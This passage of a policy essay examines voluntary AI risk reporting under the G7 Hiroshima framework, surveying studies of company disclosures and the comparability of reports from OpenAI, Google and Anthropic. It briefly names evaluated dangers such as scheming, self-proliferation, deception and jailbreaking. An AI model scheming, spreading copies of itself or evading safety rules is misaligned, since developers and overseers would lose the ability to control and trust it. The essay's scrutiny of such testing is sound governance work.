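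The ministers were more cautious about common methods. They agreed to consider introducing shared ways of assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*, and discussed rapid reporting and responses to cyberattacks that involve advanced AI. Even this may overstate their agreement. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe, describes the October text as a summary by the French presidency that not all participants approved. The French minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that the United States was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment.

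A White House official told Politico that the French proposal for a high-level group was vaguely defined and could create unnecessary bureaucracy. France hopes to resume the talks in December. Its influence over the agenda will shrink in 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 presidency. A common assessment method for the whole G7 will need the support of the United States, which declined to sign in October.

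France has meanwhile pursued the same aim with a different group. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations signed a declaration on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and two G7 members, Canada and France. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI were not among the first signatories, though the declaration remains open to them.

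The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing work such as the Hiroshima Process and the Seoul commitments. The risks they name are dangerous misuse, growing autonomy, models behaving in ways their developers did not intend, and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results.

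Nearly everything on that list is a test or a tool for testing. Shared tests would help, since two developers may now use different tests for the same danger. But if the repository showed only that a model could help with a cyberattack, readers would not know what its developer had done to reduce that risk. The declaration would be more useful if its signatories also published test results from before and after they applied their safeguards.

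### The missing link between risks and measures

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recommend asking companies to state which AI risks they face and which mitigations address each one, so that outsiders can judge whether a company is managing the risks that matter most. Otherwise, a company can describe a thorough process without naming any risks or mitigations.

The Hiroshima questionnaire makes it easy to list safeguards without saying which risks they address. Both versions have one section for identifying and evaluating risks and another for managing them. An organisation can list ten risks in the first and ten safeguards in the second, and a reader has to guess how they match. All ten safeguards might address privacy, leaving the other nine risks without any.

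Saeri and colleagues based their recommendation on a study of large companies' public statements. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value on 15 December 2025 and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 documents, including each company's annual report and any others about its AI risks or AI governance. They searched the text for relevant keywords and used a language model to label the passages, and people checked every company-risk classification.

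The labels came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into 24 types. The researchers counted a risk as acknowledged if the company had publicly recognised that it exists or is relevant, even if the company described no response. They also compared the results with the judgements of 272 experts on how severe each risk was and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus about eight points. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. The experts also rated one of these, weapons and cyberattacks, among the most severe risks. But almost no companies acknowledged dangerous capabilities or the risk that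 competition pushes developers to neglect safety.

Companies that develop general-purpose AI showed the same pattern. Of these, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals that conflict with what people want. Only the developers can do much about misalignment, because they decide how to train the model. Yet the researchers found that, in general, the companies with the greatest responsibility for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it.

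The 15% figure does not cover the whole frontier, because Saeri and colleagues selected companies by market value and so left out developers that were not publicly listed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have written a good deal about misalignment, so including them would probably have raised the figure. The 200 large listed companies also probably include only a small number of general-purpose developers, so a few companies could change the percentage substantially. Companies can acknowledge a risk without responding to it, so the 85% for discrimination does not show how many of them have reduced that risk.

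One objection to linking every risk with a measure is that the two rarely match one to one. Limiting access to model weights helps against several kinds of misuse, while preventing biological misuse takes several measures. Organisations could list a measure more than once to account for this. A more serious objection is that publicly listing risks that lack adequate measures would help attackers find weaknesses. Developers could reasonably withhold such details but still say which risks they have addressed and what general type of safeguard they use.

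### Three answers about biological misuse

In a hypothetical example of how much the parts of an answer matter, three developers answer a question about the risk that someone will use their models to help make a biological weapon.

The first developer writes that it takes biological risks extremely seriously, has a board-approved biosecurity policy, and requires a committee of senior staff to review every new model. This answer covers only governance, so readers can't tell whether the committee demanded excellent safeguards or none.

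The second developer writes that a filter checks every request and response, blocks content that would help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and alerts staff, who suspend the accounts of people who keep trying. The developer has named a measure and explained how it reduces the risk, but a reader still cannot tell whether it works. The filter might stop nearly every dangerous request, or it might miss any written in French.

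The third answer describes the same filter and adds a test. Outside biologists made 1,000 attempts to get dangerous information from the model. They succeeded 430 times without the filter and 12 times with it. All the attempts were in English, and the developer has not yet tested other languages. This answer includes a risk, a measure and a test that shows how much difference the measure makes. It also describes some of the remaining risk by reporting the 12 successes and the untested languages.

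Even so, the third developer's 1.2% failure rate is for a single attempt, and a determined attacker would try more than once. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.988^100 ≈ 0.70). Real attempts are not independent. An attacker may learn from each failure, which raises the chance, or staff may suspend the account after the fifth try, which lowers it. Account suspensions, which the second and third developers both describe, could therefore matter as much as the filter, but the test did not cover them.

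The 12 successes might also have produced only facts that any student could find in a textbook, or they might have included the one step that a would-be attacker could not have worked out alone. To judge the remaining risk, a reader would need the biologists' view of how much those answers helped. None of the three developers has mentioned the security of its model weights, although anyone who stole them could run the model without the filter and get a result closer to 430 successes than to 12.

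## What public reporting is meant to achieve

Public reporting lets others use what a developer has learned about its own safeguards. If a developer publishes measurements of how well its filter for dangerous biological content works, a hospital could consider them when choosing a model, a government could use them when drafting rules, and a rival developer might learn that its own filter performs worse.

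Transparency means making information about practices available to people outside the organisation in a form they can use. A document's transparency depends on who learns what from it and what they can then do. For example, a buyer in Lyon may learn nothing from a 60-page policy, but would know to test the filter first if the developer disclosed in one sentence that nobody had tested it in French.

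According to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework*, the G7 launched the framework to encourage transparency and accountability, and expected the results to make risk mitigation measures easier to compare and to help spread good practices. The OECD now adds that taking part lets organisations demonstrate their approach to trustworthy AI. The OECD doesn't explain in either place how any of this would make AI less dangerous. Bogen and colleagues recommended that the framework's organisers work out a clearer "theory of change", an account of the steps by which reporting leads to the results they want.

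### Four kinds of record

Organisations write down how they handle AI risks for several purposes, and a report under the framework serves only some of them.

| Record | What it covers | Who can read it | What readers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documentation | Details of data, models, tests and decisions | The organisation's own staff | Find and fix problems |
| Confidential report to a government | Sensitive matters, such as serious incidents | Officials | Investigate, warn others or change the rules |
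| System card | One model or system, with its tests and known limits | Anyone | Decide whether that system suits a task |
| Report under the framework | Practices across an organisation | Anyone | Judge how the organisation handles risk, and borrow ideas |

If testers find a prompt that defeats a filter, the engineers need the exact prompt. Officials may need it too if other companies' filters have the same weakness. The public needs to know what kind of weakness it was and whether the developer fixed it, but publishing the prompt would help attackers. Bogen and colleagues therefore treat internal documentation and public disclosure as separate activities. They think public reporting alone is unlikely to make companies manage risk thoroughly.

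Some researchers would send the most useful information to a much smaller group than the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme to raise awareness of risks, give developers reasons to adopt safer practices, and let governments see enough to regulate well. Only governments would learn about current and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own.

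Anyone can read the reports filed under the Hiroshima framework, including a developer that has never filed one, so companies have good reason to leave out whatever a rival or an attacker could exploit. But a confidential scheme would give customers and journalists no information. Saeri and colleagues argue that companies should report both publicly and confidentially, because only a public record lets outsiders compare companies and follow changes over time. They point to cybersecurity in the United States, where listed companies must publicly describe how they manage the risk, while operators of critical infrastructure give regulators the details of incidents in confidence.

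Few confidential reporting channels existed for AI in August 2026. Saeri and colleagues list the EU's requirement that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents to its AI Office, and a similar duty for frontier developers in California. Most other large companies had no channel designed for AI risks.

### Whom the first companies wrote for

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, asked companies why they had taken part. The researchers, who work at Japanese universities, interviewed staff by video at 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations in April and May 2025. Seven were Japanese, including NEC, NTT and SoftBank. The other four were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. Most of the interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke anonymously and for themselves.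 On 3 June 2025, the researchers discussed their findings at the University of Tokyo with Japanese officials, academics and most of the interviewees.

They found that companies wrote for five audiences:

- international bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, to show that the company follows emerging global norms;
- governments and regulators, to earn their trust and influence future rules;
- business customers and technical partners, to support purchasing decisions and make clear who is responsible for which risks;
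- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs, to build trust and the company's brand;
- the company's own employees, to give departments a shared understanding of AI governance.

These readers need different things. An engineer at a customer's firm wants to know how the company tests its models, while a student wants plain language and familiar examples. Ema and colleagues suggested that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report. This would take almost no effort and would help readers understand why one company wrote 60 pages and another about ten.

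The eight organisations that the researchers did not manage to interview included Anthropic, AI21, Fayston Preparatory School and the consultancy Data Privacy and AI, so the findings mostly describe large companies. The findings also leave out every company that decided not to report.

Business groups also support the framework because companies that sell in many countries would like to explain their practices once for all of them. Business at OECD, which represents business at the OECD, called the framework a "promising potential tool" for coherent global governance in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025), and it wants different countries' rules to work together. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (July 2026), Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, regards the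 patchwork of national rules as a primary obstacle to responsible AI adoption. She says companies need a common language for describing how they make AI trustworthy, particularly now that agents can make purchases and run code.

Salesforce helped revise the questionnaire, so it is hardly neutral. Its argument is plausible, but companies would save the same money with a common form that had no difficult questions. Business support is therefore better evidence that the framework is convenient than that it reduces risk.

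### The argument in four premises

For public reports to make AI safer by informing outsiders, four things have to be true:

1. Companies disclose something that was not already public.
2. Somebody reads it and uses it.
3. Readers reward better practice, through what they buy, whom they trust or which policies they adopt.
4. Companies respond by improving what they do as well as how they describe it.

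Each premise depends on the one before. Customers cannot reward a company for safeguards they do not know about, and without the prospect of that reward, companies lack that incentive to improve their safeguards.

### New information

Some of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed had answered the questionnaire mainly by rearranging what their companies had already published. Others had to collect new information internally and prepare extra documents. In the pilot of version 2.0, the OECD told participants that the form would take about three to four hours, which is enough time to summarise existing policies but not to run a serious new test.

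This premise is weakest for frontier developers, which already publish system cards and safety frameworks and, as Bogen and colleagues found, draw heavily on them in their reports. It is stronger for firms that sell to other businesses. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, those firms often share information about their systems privately with clients, so a public report may be where researchers or prospective customers first see it.

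Information that is already public can be worth reporting if it is hard to find. Someone who wants to know how a large developer guards against insiders, handles incidents and labels AI-generated images might otherwise have to search dozens of web pages. A report saves them that work only if the company states its answers in the report instead of filling it with links.

### Readers

Bogen and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI and received 110 responses. Among those who gave an affiliation, researchers were the largest group, and the others included developers, deployers, policymakers and public interest groups. About half of all respondents knew of the framework but did not know it in detail.

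The researchers used a convenience sample, recruiting respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. People reached this way probably follow AI governance more closely than a typical purchasing manager does, which would make awareness look higher than it is. But the researchers also sought out some people who were less familiar with the framework, which would make awareness look lower. The survey therefore can't show what share of any wider group has heard of the reports. It does show that many people in the field had only a vague idea of them, even though one would expect these people to be among the first readers.

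Several interviewees from reporting companies also told Ema and colleagues that people outside their companies, and some of their own coworkers, did not understand the framework's significance.

Public reports can be useful even if few people read them. Few people read company accounts, but analysts and journalists do, and many others rely on what they write. Researchers and specialist organisations likewise collected and compared climate disclosures before any common format existed. AI reports already have some expert readers, including OECD staff, Japanese officials and academics. The reporting companies also read one another's answers, and they told the OECD that they valued being able to benchmark themselves.

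Buyers are the group most obviously missing from the reports' readers. Bogen and colleagues describe what a company choosing between AI suppliers could look for in the reports, such as how a supplier handles bugs, its test results and whether outsiders have audited it. But they give no example of a purchase that depended on a report, and they suggest that many deployers either do not know about the framework or do not consider it relevant to them.

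### Rewards

Some companies expect to benefit from reporting. Those that sell to businesses told Ema and colleagues that they wrote detailed, technical reports because customers could use them when assessing suppliers. Another interviewee thought that recognition from shareholders and institutional investors could become a strong incentive, which implies that it was not one yet.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large deployers should count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they award contracts, partnerships or funding. This could be the most effective of the proposed changes, because governments can make it without passing a law. It would also benefit companies that already report. Three of them, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, donate to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time of publication. Brookings states that donations did not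 influence the findings.

Saeri and colleagues argue that companies currently gain little credit for disclosing AI risks and may attract criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. For example, a developer that reports 12 dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts can look worse than one that has never counted its dangerous answers.

Economists commonly argue that once the best companies disclose, readers become suspicious of the rest, so the next best disclose too, until only the worst have any reason to stay silent. In practice, this process often stops early. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the questionnaire had reported by late November 2025, according to Bogen and colleagues. A few of the 17, such as the non-profit SaferAI, had no obvious reason to file, but Meta and Mistral AI were also on the task force and had not reported. Any harm these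 two developers have suffered from staying silent has not been enough to persuade them to report.

Rewarding companies for reporting doesn't encourage better risk mitigation unless readers can also tell good practice from bad. Ema and colleagues want the framework to give companies credit for being transparent, and some participants wanted people to see filing a report as commendable in itself. Companies also hope that a report will reduce the work of complying with national laws. These rewards might persuade more companies to take part, but a careless company could earn them as easily as a careful one.

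### Better practice or better wording

The most encouraging evidence is about the effects of reporting inside companies. Many interviewees told Ema and colleagues that preparing the report had brought departments together and made them reflect on their own practices. Participants told the OECD much the same, and said the work had helped clarify who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues add that the process can help an organisation find gaps and consolidate scattered policies.

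Preparing a report might itself reduce a risk. For example, a company's lawyers might think the security team handles complaints about a chatbot, while the security team thinks customer service does. Whoever drafts the answer about incident reports will discover that nobody does, and the company can put someone in charge before it misses a serious complaint.

This benefit does not depend on outsiders reading the report, so it could survive even if the premises about readers and rewards were false. Ema and her colleagues have since based their advice to companies on it. In the foreword to the *HAIP Handbook*, their guide for participants, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2026) hope that organisations will embed AI governance "not as paperwork, but as a living culture".

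A sceptic would answer that a company could get the same benefit from a private review, and that publication adds mostly public relations. Bogen and colleagues warn that readers and participants may come to see the reports as a publicity or compliance exercise unless people understand how companies carry out the practices they describe. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental and social reporting in which companies used disclosure strategically instead of changing their practices. They also cite early work on corporate AI ethics principles, which found that publishing the principles did not show that practice had changed.

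The evidence for internal benefits is inconclusive. It comes largely from the people who wrote the reports, who probably want to think the work was worthwhile. Ema and colleagues mention no safeguard that a company added because of the questionnaire. Some interviewees praised the internal coordination, but several Japanese companies said that explaining the process to other departments was a significant challenge.

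Publishing a review gives a company an outside reason to finish it and gives employees a public statement to hold their managers to, which a private review can't do. Companies could show whether this leads to better practice. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies explain how their governance has changed over time and separate the measures they have in place from those they only plan. For example, a company filing its second report could name one safeguard it didn't have when it filed its first, and say what prompted it.

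Kolt and colleagues are more optimistic that reporting can push less cautious developers to invest in safety. Their argument relies partly on outside experts being able to verify developers' claims, and the OECD does not certify the reports it publishes.

### The comparison with climate reporting

Supporters of AI reporting can cite climate disclosure as a precedent, since it began voluntarily and later became law. According to Saeri and colleagues, companies first described their emissions and climate risks in inconsistent formats, and researchers gathered and measured what they had published. In 2017, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures issued common recommendations, which have since become part of mandatory international standards. Saeri and colleagues place AI at the start of the same path, with the Hiroshima questionnaire as a first attempt at a common format.

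Some evidence that mandatory reporting changes behaviour comes from the United Kingdom, which in 2013 began requiring UK-incorporated listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The law did not require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they cut their emissions anyway.

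The researchers used the EU's emissions trading register, which records emissions from individual sites such as steelworks and paper mills. They traced each site to its owner, then compared firms covered by the UK rule with listed firms in other EU countries between 2009 and 2018. They left out the power sector because UK electricity producers faced an extra carbon charge from 2013.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose that emissions fell from 100 to 90 in the other countries over the period and from 100 to 83 at the UK firms. New technology or a weak economy may have lowered emissions in both groups, so the researchers would credit the rule only with the gap between 90 and 83, a reduction of about 8%.

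Downar and colleagues also found that emissions fell by about 8% in the real data. The estimate was about 10% when they paired each UK firm with a firm in the same broad industry that had started with similar emissions. Emissions per pound of sales also fell by roughly 10%, so the firms had not simply shrunk. Their gross margins (the share of sales left after production costs) did not change significantly.

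The rule had this effect even though each site's emissions were already public. Under the rule, readers no longer had to work out which sites a company owned and add up the figures. This is good evidence that gathering scattered information in one place can matter, and it supports the case for AI reports that contain little new information.

The result is less encouraging for voluntary reporting. More than two-thirds of the UK firms already reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme, yet the UK firms' emissions still fell further, relative to those of other European firms, once the law applied. Voluntary reporting may have had an earlier effect that the study did not measure, but it evidently left room for considerable further cuts.

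The order of events also fits the analogy poorly. The UK rule came four years before the 2017 recommendations, so the common framework, which Saeri and colleagues place before the law, cannot have caused the 8% cut. The UK could act early because companies already had an agreed unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. It combines several greenhouse gases in one figure, so readers can see at once whether a company's total went up or down.

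AI risk has no standard unit of measurement. If a developer reports 40 red-team exercises this year and 20 last year, it may have become more careful, released more models or encountered more problems. Nobody can say that a company has cut its AI risk by 8%, so readers would struggle to reward it for doing so.

Three other conditions helped the UK rule and are missing from the Hiroshima framework:

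- Companies with embarrassing figures had to publish them, and directors could be fined if they failed to take reasonable steps to comply. An AI company with something to hide can decline to report.
- Independent verifiers checked the site data that Downar and colleagues used, so a real fall in emissions was hard to confuse with better wording.
- Firms knew how to cut emissions, for example by switching fuels or buying more efficient equipment, and under the EU's trading scheme each tonne saved was worth money. Developers have no comparably sure method of preventing misalignment, and no market pays them for it.

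The UK study also has limits. It covers only one rule in one country, the same law introduced other environmental reporting duties, and Downar and colleagues could not rule out a separate event that affected only UK firms.

They cite another case that is closer to AI because it concerns safety. A US law required mining companies to include accidents and safety citations in their annual reports. Accidents can be counted, as tonnes of carbon dioxide can. The information was already public, as in the UK, but mines became safer after companies had to present it to investors.

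The nearest equivalent for AI would be a public count of serious incidents under a shared definition. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, but those reports are confidential, so customers and investors cannot respond to them as they could to the mining figures. Publishing totals would let them track incidents from year to year. It would also give developers a reason to look less hard for incidents, unless outsiders could check the count.

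## When two reports can be compared

Two reports are comparable when a reader can attribute differences between them to the organisations' practices and not to how they answered the questions. The OECD gives comparability as one of the framework's aims, and readers need it to recognise and reward better risk mitigation. For example, a hospital choosing between two developers might find that one reports using outside testers and the other doesn't mention any. The second developer may have no outside testers, but it may also have read the question differently or put the information on its website instead.

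### Five conditions

A difference between two answers is good evidence of a difference in practice only if both organisations:

- answered the same question and understood it in the same way;
- wrote about the same unit, such as the whole company or a single model;
- wrote in the same role, such as model developer or deployer;
- described their practices at about the same date;
- gave the same kind of evidence, such as a test result or a description of a policy.

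A mismatch in any of these can create a false difference or hide a real one. Suppose two developers both spend four weeks attacking every new model before release. One writes about the whole company and reports that it tests all its models. The other writes about its latest model and lists 300 attacks. The second looks more thorough, although both do the same work.

### How the first 24 reports differed

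Under version 1, every organisation received the same 39 questions. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* describes two types, open-ended questions and yes/no questions with optional space for an explanation. The OECD marked only one of the 39 as yes/no in its downloadable questionnaire, the question on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks.

Some of the open questions combined several questions. In one item, the OECD asked whether an organisation uses risk metrics and with what caveats, whether a diverse range of people can report incidents, and whether it rewards people who disclose risks. A company could answer one part at length and skip the others, and readers would not know whether it had overlooked them or had nothing to report.

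The wording also encouraged general answers. Bogen and colleagues found that many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which did not elicit details of what the organisation does. On privacy, companies tended to say they had policies but gave little detail about, for example, how they obscure personal information in training data.

The OECD set no length limit, and the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues list run from 9 to 60 pages, with a median of 17.5. Company size does not explain the spread. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, filed a 22-page report, more than twice as long as Anthropic's. The five frontier developers' reports covered almost the whole range, while all nine Japanese reports had between 10 and 18 pages. If a 60-page report doesn't mention a safeguard, the company quite possibly lacks it, but the same omission from a 10-page report is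 much weaker evidence.

Companies told the OECD that they were unsure whether to describe the whole organisation or specific AI systems, and whether to write as a developer or a deployer. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 companies described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about models.

These counts limit how many comparisons are possible. The 24 reports make 276 pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2). The 13 company-wide reports make 78 pairs and the ten mixed reports make 45, while the single model-specific report has no match. If reports are matched by role instead, the eight written mainly as developer make 28 pairs and the six written mainly as deployer make 15. The other ten have no single role to match.

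| What the two reports share | Pairs | Share of all 276 |
|---|---|---|
| The same scope | 123 | 45% |
| The same single role, developer or deployer | 43 | 16% |
| Both | Between 15 and 43 | 5% to 16% |

The last row is a range because the published totals do not show how scope and role overlap. If scope and role were unrelated, about 19 pairs (7%) would share both. The 45% is a high estimate because it includes pairs of mixed reports, which may cover very different models. Counting only pairs of company-wide reports would reduce it to 28%.

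Two whole reports must share a scope and a role to be compared fairly, but that is not enough. A school and a telecoms company might both write as deployers about their whole organisations and still have few risks in common. Even two similar companies might describe different periods or offer different kinds of evidence.

According to the OECD's list, the first round of reports appeared between 15 February and 29 December 2025, a period long enough for a frontier developer to replace its main model. The list gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date for all of the first 31 reports under version 2.0, but 16 of them cover the second quarter of 2026 and 15 cover the third. The reporting period is therefore a better basis for comparison than the publication date.

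The evidence in the first round was usually descriptive. Companies described red-teaming programmes and safety evaluations, but Bogen and colleagues found that they rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most also did not clearly separate existing governance processes from planned or trial ones, so one company's working safeguard could look much like another's plan. The researchers attribute this partly to the questionnaire, because the OECD designed it to document approaches, not to measure how well they work.

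### One question put to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

In version 1, the OECD asked organisations to describe how they test whether a model or system is fit to move beyond development, and gave red-teaming as an example. The answers from OpenAI (2025), Google and Anthropic (2025) should be among the easiest to compare, because all three companies train frontier models and answered the same question, and the OECD's list dates their reports within three days of each other.

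| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | Five paragraphs | Eight paragraphs | One sentence |
| Who tests from outside | A network of experts, the evaluators METR and Apollo, and the US and UK AI Safety Institutes | People taking part in hacking events, research grants and vulnerability rewards | Not in the answer |
| Number of testers | More than 100 outside red-teamers for the model GPT-4o | Not in the answer | Not in the answer |
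| Dangers named | Scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims), autonomy and AI research ability, all for the model o1 | Self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), cyberattacks, harm to children and persuasion | None |
| Role in decisions | Outside assessors' results inform its review of models | Test results help inform launch decisions | Not in the answer |

Anthropic refers readers to the "Internal and External Risk Assessments" section of its Transparency Hub, which is part of its website. In a document from the hub, Anthropic describes internal and external red-teaming for problems such as deception and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). It lists these among techniques it "may employ", so the wording doesn't show how often it uses them.

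OpenAI disclosed more about its outside testers in this answer than Google or Anthropic did, but that doesn't mean it tests more. Google may have used 200 outside testers without giving the number, and Anthropic's one-sentence answer is no evidence that its testing is brief.

OpenAI's figure is also hard to use because the company does not say how many hours the red-teamers worked or what share of their attacks succeeded. It says that they spoke 45 languages between them, came from 29 countries and had access to versions of GPT-4o over several months. GPT-4o launched in May 2024, 11 months before the report, so the figure doesn't establish how many people tested OpenAI's newer models. In answering this question, none of the three companies states what test result would stop a release.

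The three also differ in what they report on. OpenAI describes a company-wide process and uses two named models as examples. Google separates tests of its models from tests of the applications it builds on them, so a company that ran the same tests but reported only those on its models would seem to do less testing. Google also uses "evaluations" mainly for tests for known risks and "red-teaming" for a search that includes unknown ones. OpenAI does not make this distinction in its answer.

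All three companies answered "yes" to the yes/no question about incident reports, so their answers match, but readers learn almost nothing about how they use the reports. Google explained its answer at the end of the section. It collects users' feedback, including thumbs up and thumbs down, has teams for responding to incidents, and has signed an agreement to share information about threats with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Anthropic mentioned the same agreement three sections later, in reply to another question, so someone who compared only the answers to the incident question would wrongly think only Google had signed it.

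### Why well-resourced companies could be least direct

Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency Hub in 36 of its 39 answers. The other three are its "yes" on incident reports and its answers about training staff and telling users they are dealing with an AI. It answered a five-part question on security by naming two sections of the hub. One part was about whether Anthropic has a programme to detect insider threats, and a reader can't tell from the reply itself whether it does.

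About a third of the 24 reports relied heavily on links, and Anthropic's was the clearest case. Some organisations used links to add detail to a full answer, and others used them instead of answering in full. Bogen and colleagues found that larger companies with many public documents tended to link more, while smaller organisations with few were more likely to write out their answers in full.

The researchers think that companies under intense public scrutiny may prefer to direct readers to documents they manage themselves. Competition and exposure to regulation probably also influence how much they disclose. Directing readers to their own documents may also have an innocent explanation, since a company that answers several disclosure schemes can maintain one set of pages for all of them. Rewriting the pages for each scheme would create more versions to check and more chances of contradiction.

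Well-resourced companies do not always write short reports; Microsoft's was 60 pages long. Direct answers can also be poor ones. Telecoms operators and IT services firms methodically described their ethics committees, security procedures and legal reviews, but according to Bogen and colleagues they engaged little with risks specific to AI. Some smaller developers gave detailed answers about testing but said little about governance, and others mixed substance with promotion.

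Links also make it hard to know what a company was doing when it reported. For example, most of Anthropic's answers link to its *Voluntary Commitments* web page, which describes three channels through which employees can raise safety concerns. Anthropic can edit that page at any time, so readers can't tell from the report whether all three channels existed in April 2025. The Brookings researchers recommend that companies answer within the report, even if that means copying text from elsewhere, and briefly explain what any link contains. This would take little effort and give readers a fixed record for each reporting date.

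### What tick-boxes make countable

Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions, and many combine tick-boxes with space for a description. The OECD says this makes reported practices easier to compare, because readers can see how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

For the question on how organisations identify and evaluate vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, the OECD lists 17 practices, including internal red-teaming, independent third-party red-teaming, public benchmarks and impact assessments. Readers can now count these practices by adding up the ticks. Under version 1, they had to decide whether a phrase such as "experts test our systems" referred to red-teaming.

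But two developers can both truthfully tick "internal red teaming" after very different amounts of work. One might pay five specialists to attack a model full-time for 12 weeks, which is 2,400 hours of work at 40 hours a week. Another might have two employees attack a chatbot for an afternoon, which is about eight hours in total.

In a footnote, the OECD defines red-teaming as imitating an adversary's attack on an organisation's security. This definition fits an attempt to break into a company's network better than an attempt to get a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, which frontier developers also call red-teaming. A company that applies the footnote strictly and one that follows the usual practice in AI could therefore both report red-teaming but mean quite different tests.

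The free-text answers do not always supply the missing detail. After the list of 17 practices, the OECD asks how the organisation decides to deploy a system, including what evidence it needs, but it never asks the organisation to describe how it conducts red-teaming. A company could still give the number of testers in its answer about deployment or in the optional comments. But if only some companies do so, readers have the same difficulty as with the answers from OpenAI and Google.

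A tick for third-party red-teaming also doesn't show who controls the results. The Future of Life Institute surveyed AI companies and offered them several options for what outside evaluators may publish (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI chose more than one, explaining that evaluators may publish freely about independent tests of a released model, but that findings from red-teaming before release are confidential or need approval, and that OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Options like these can still be counted, and they show far more than a single box for outside testing.

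Some of the OECD's questions let a company answer on the basis of a single product. One asks what information organisations publish about "any of your AI products", and the choices include summaries of red-teaming results. A company that publishes these summaries for one of its 20 products can tick the same box as a company that publishes them for all 20. Organisations can also tick several roles but give only one set of answers, so if a company both trains models and uses other firms' products, readers may not know which activity an answer describes.

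A few of the old combined questions also remain, now with more restricted answers. The OECD asks in a single item whether an organisation publishes documentation on what its systems can and cannot do and whether non-technical readers can understand it. The choices are "yes", "no" and "not applicable". A developer with thorough documentation that only engineers can follow has no accurate choice, though it can add details later.

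A company may also use a measure whose box it leaves empty. On the security of testing, organisations can choose among 15 measures, giving as much detail as they consider appropriate, or describe their approach in general terms under "other", so a company that ticks none of the 15 may use all of them. Elsewhere, the OECD has made gaps easier to interpret. In the cybersecurity section, an organisation can state that its contracts assign the work to a model or infrastructure provider, and in the question on controls for AI agents it can tick "not currently implemented". Under version 1, a missing answer could have meant either of these, or that the company preferred not to answer.

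The spaces for naming tools and metrics could help readers compare reports more than the boxes do. By selecting the same entry in the OECD's catalogue, two companies can show that they use the same instrument instead of each describing it in its own words. Google's 2025 report mentions a suitable instrument, AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the engineering consortium MLCommons that has more than 24,000 prompts and reports results as grades. If two developers only named AILuminate, readers would know that both had used it but could not compare the results. For a like-for-like comparison, each developer would also have to give the benchmark version, the model it tested and the grades.

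### Comparing 2025 with 2026

The change of format makes it harder to see how practice developed between the two rounds. People answering an open question mention what comes to mind or seems important, while a list reminds them of things they would have left out. Suppose 10 of 25 organisations had mentioned rewards for reporting vulnerabilities in 2025, and 20 of 31 had ticked that item on a list in 2026. The share would have risen from 40% to 65%, but the whole increase could be due to the reminder.

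For example, in version 1 the OECD asked whether organisations had a programme to detect insider threats, as part of a longer question on security. Version 2.0 has separate checkboxes for vetting staff, monitoring unauthorised access, training, and procedures for responding to insider risks. A company that vets its staff but has no detection programme might have answered "no" in 2025 and ticked a box in 2026 without changing its practices.

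The membership changed too, so the safest comparison is between the two reports of an organisation that took part in both rounds. Even then, a tick on a subject the organisation had not mentioned before is weak evidence of change. A description of something new, such as a safeguard with a date, is more useful. The seven sections have stayed the same, so the organisation's two answers are easy to find.

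### Flexibility and a common core

Bogen and colleagues say that Version 1's open questions let organisations of different sizes, countries and business models take part, and warn that identical demands on everyone could be irrelevant, impossible to meet or misleading. For example, a small company that builds on another firm's model may know little about the data used to train it. If the OECD required a detailed answer, the company would have to guess or not take part.

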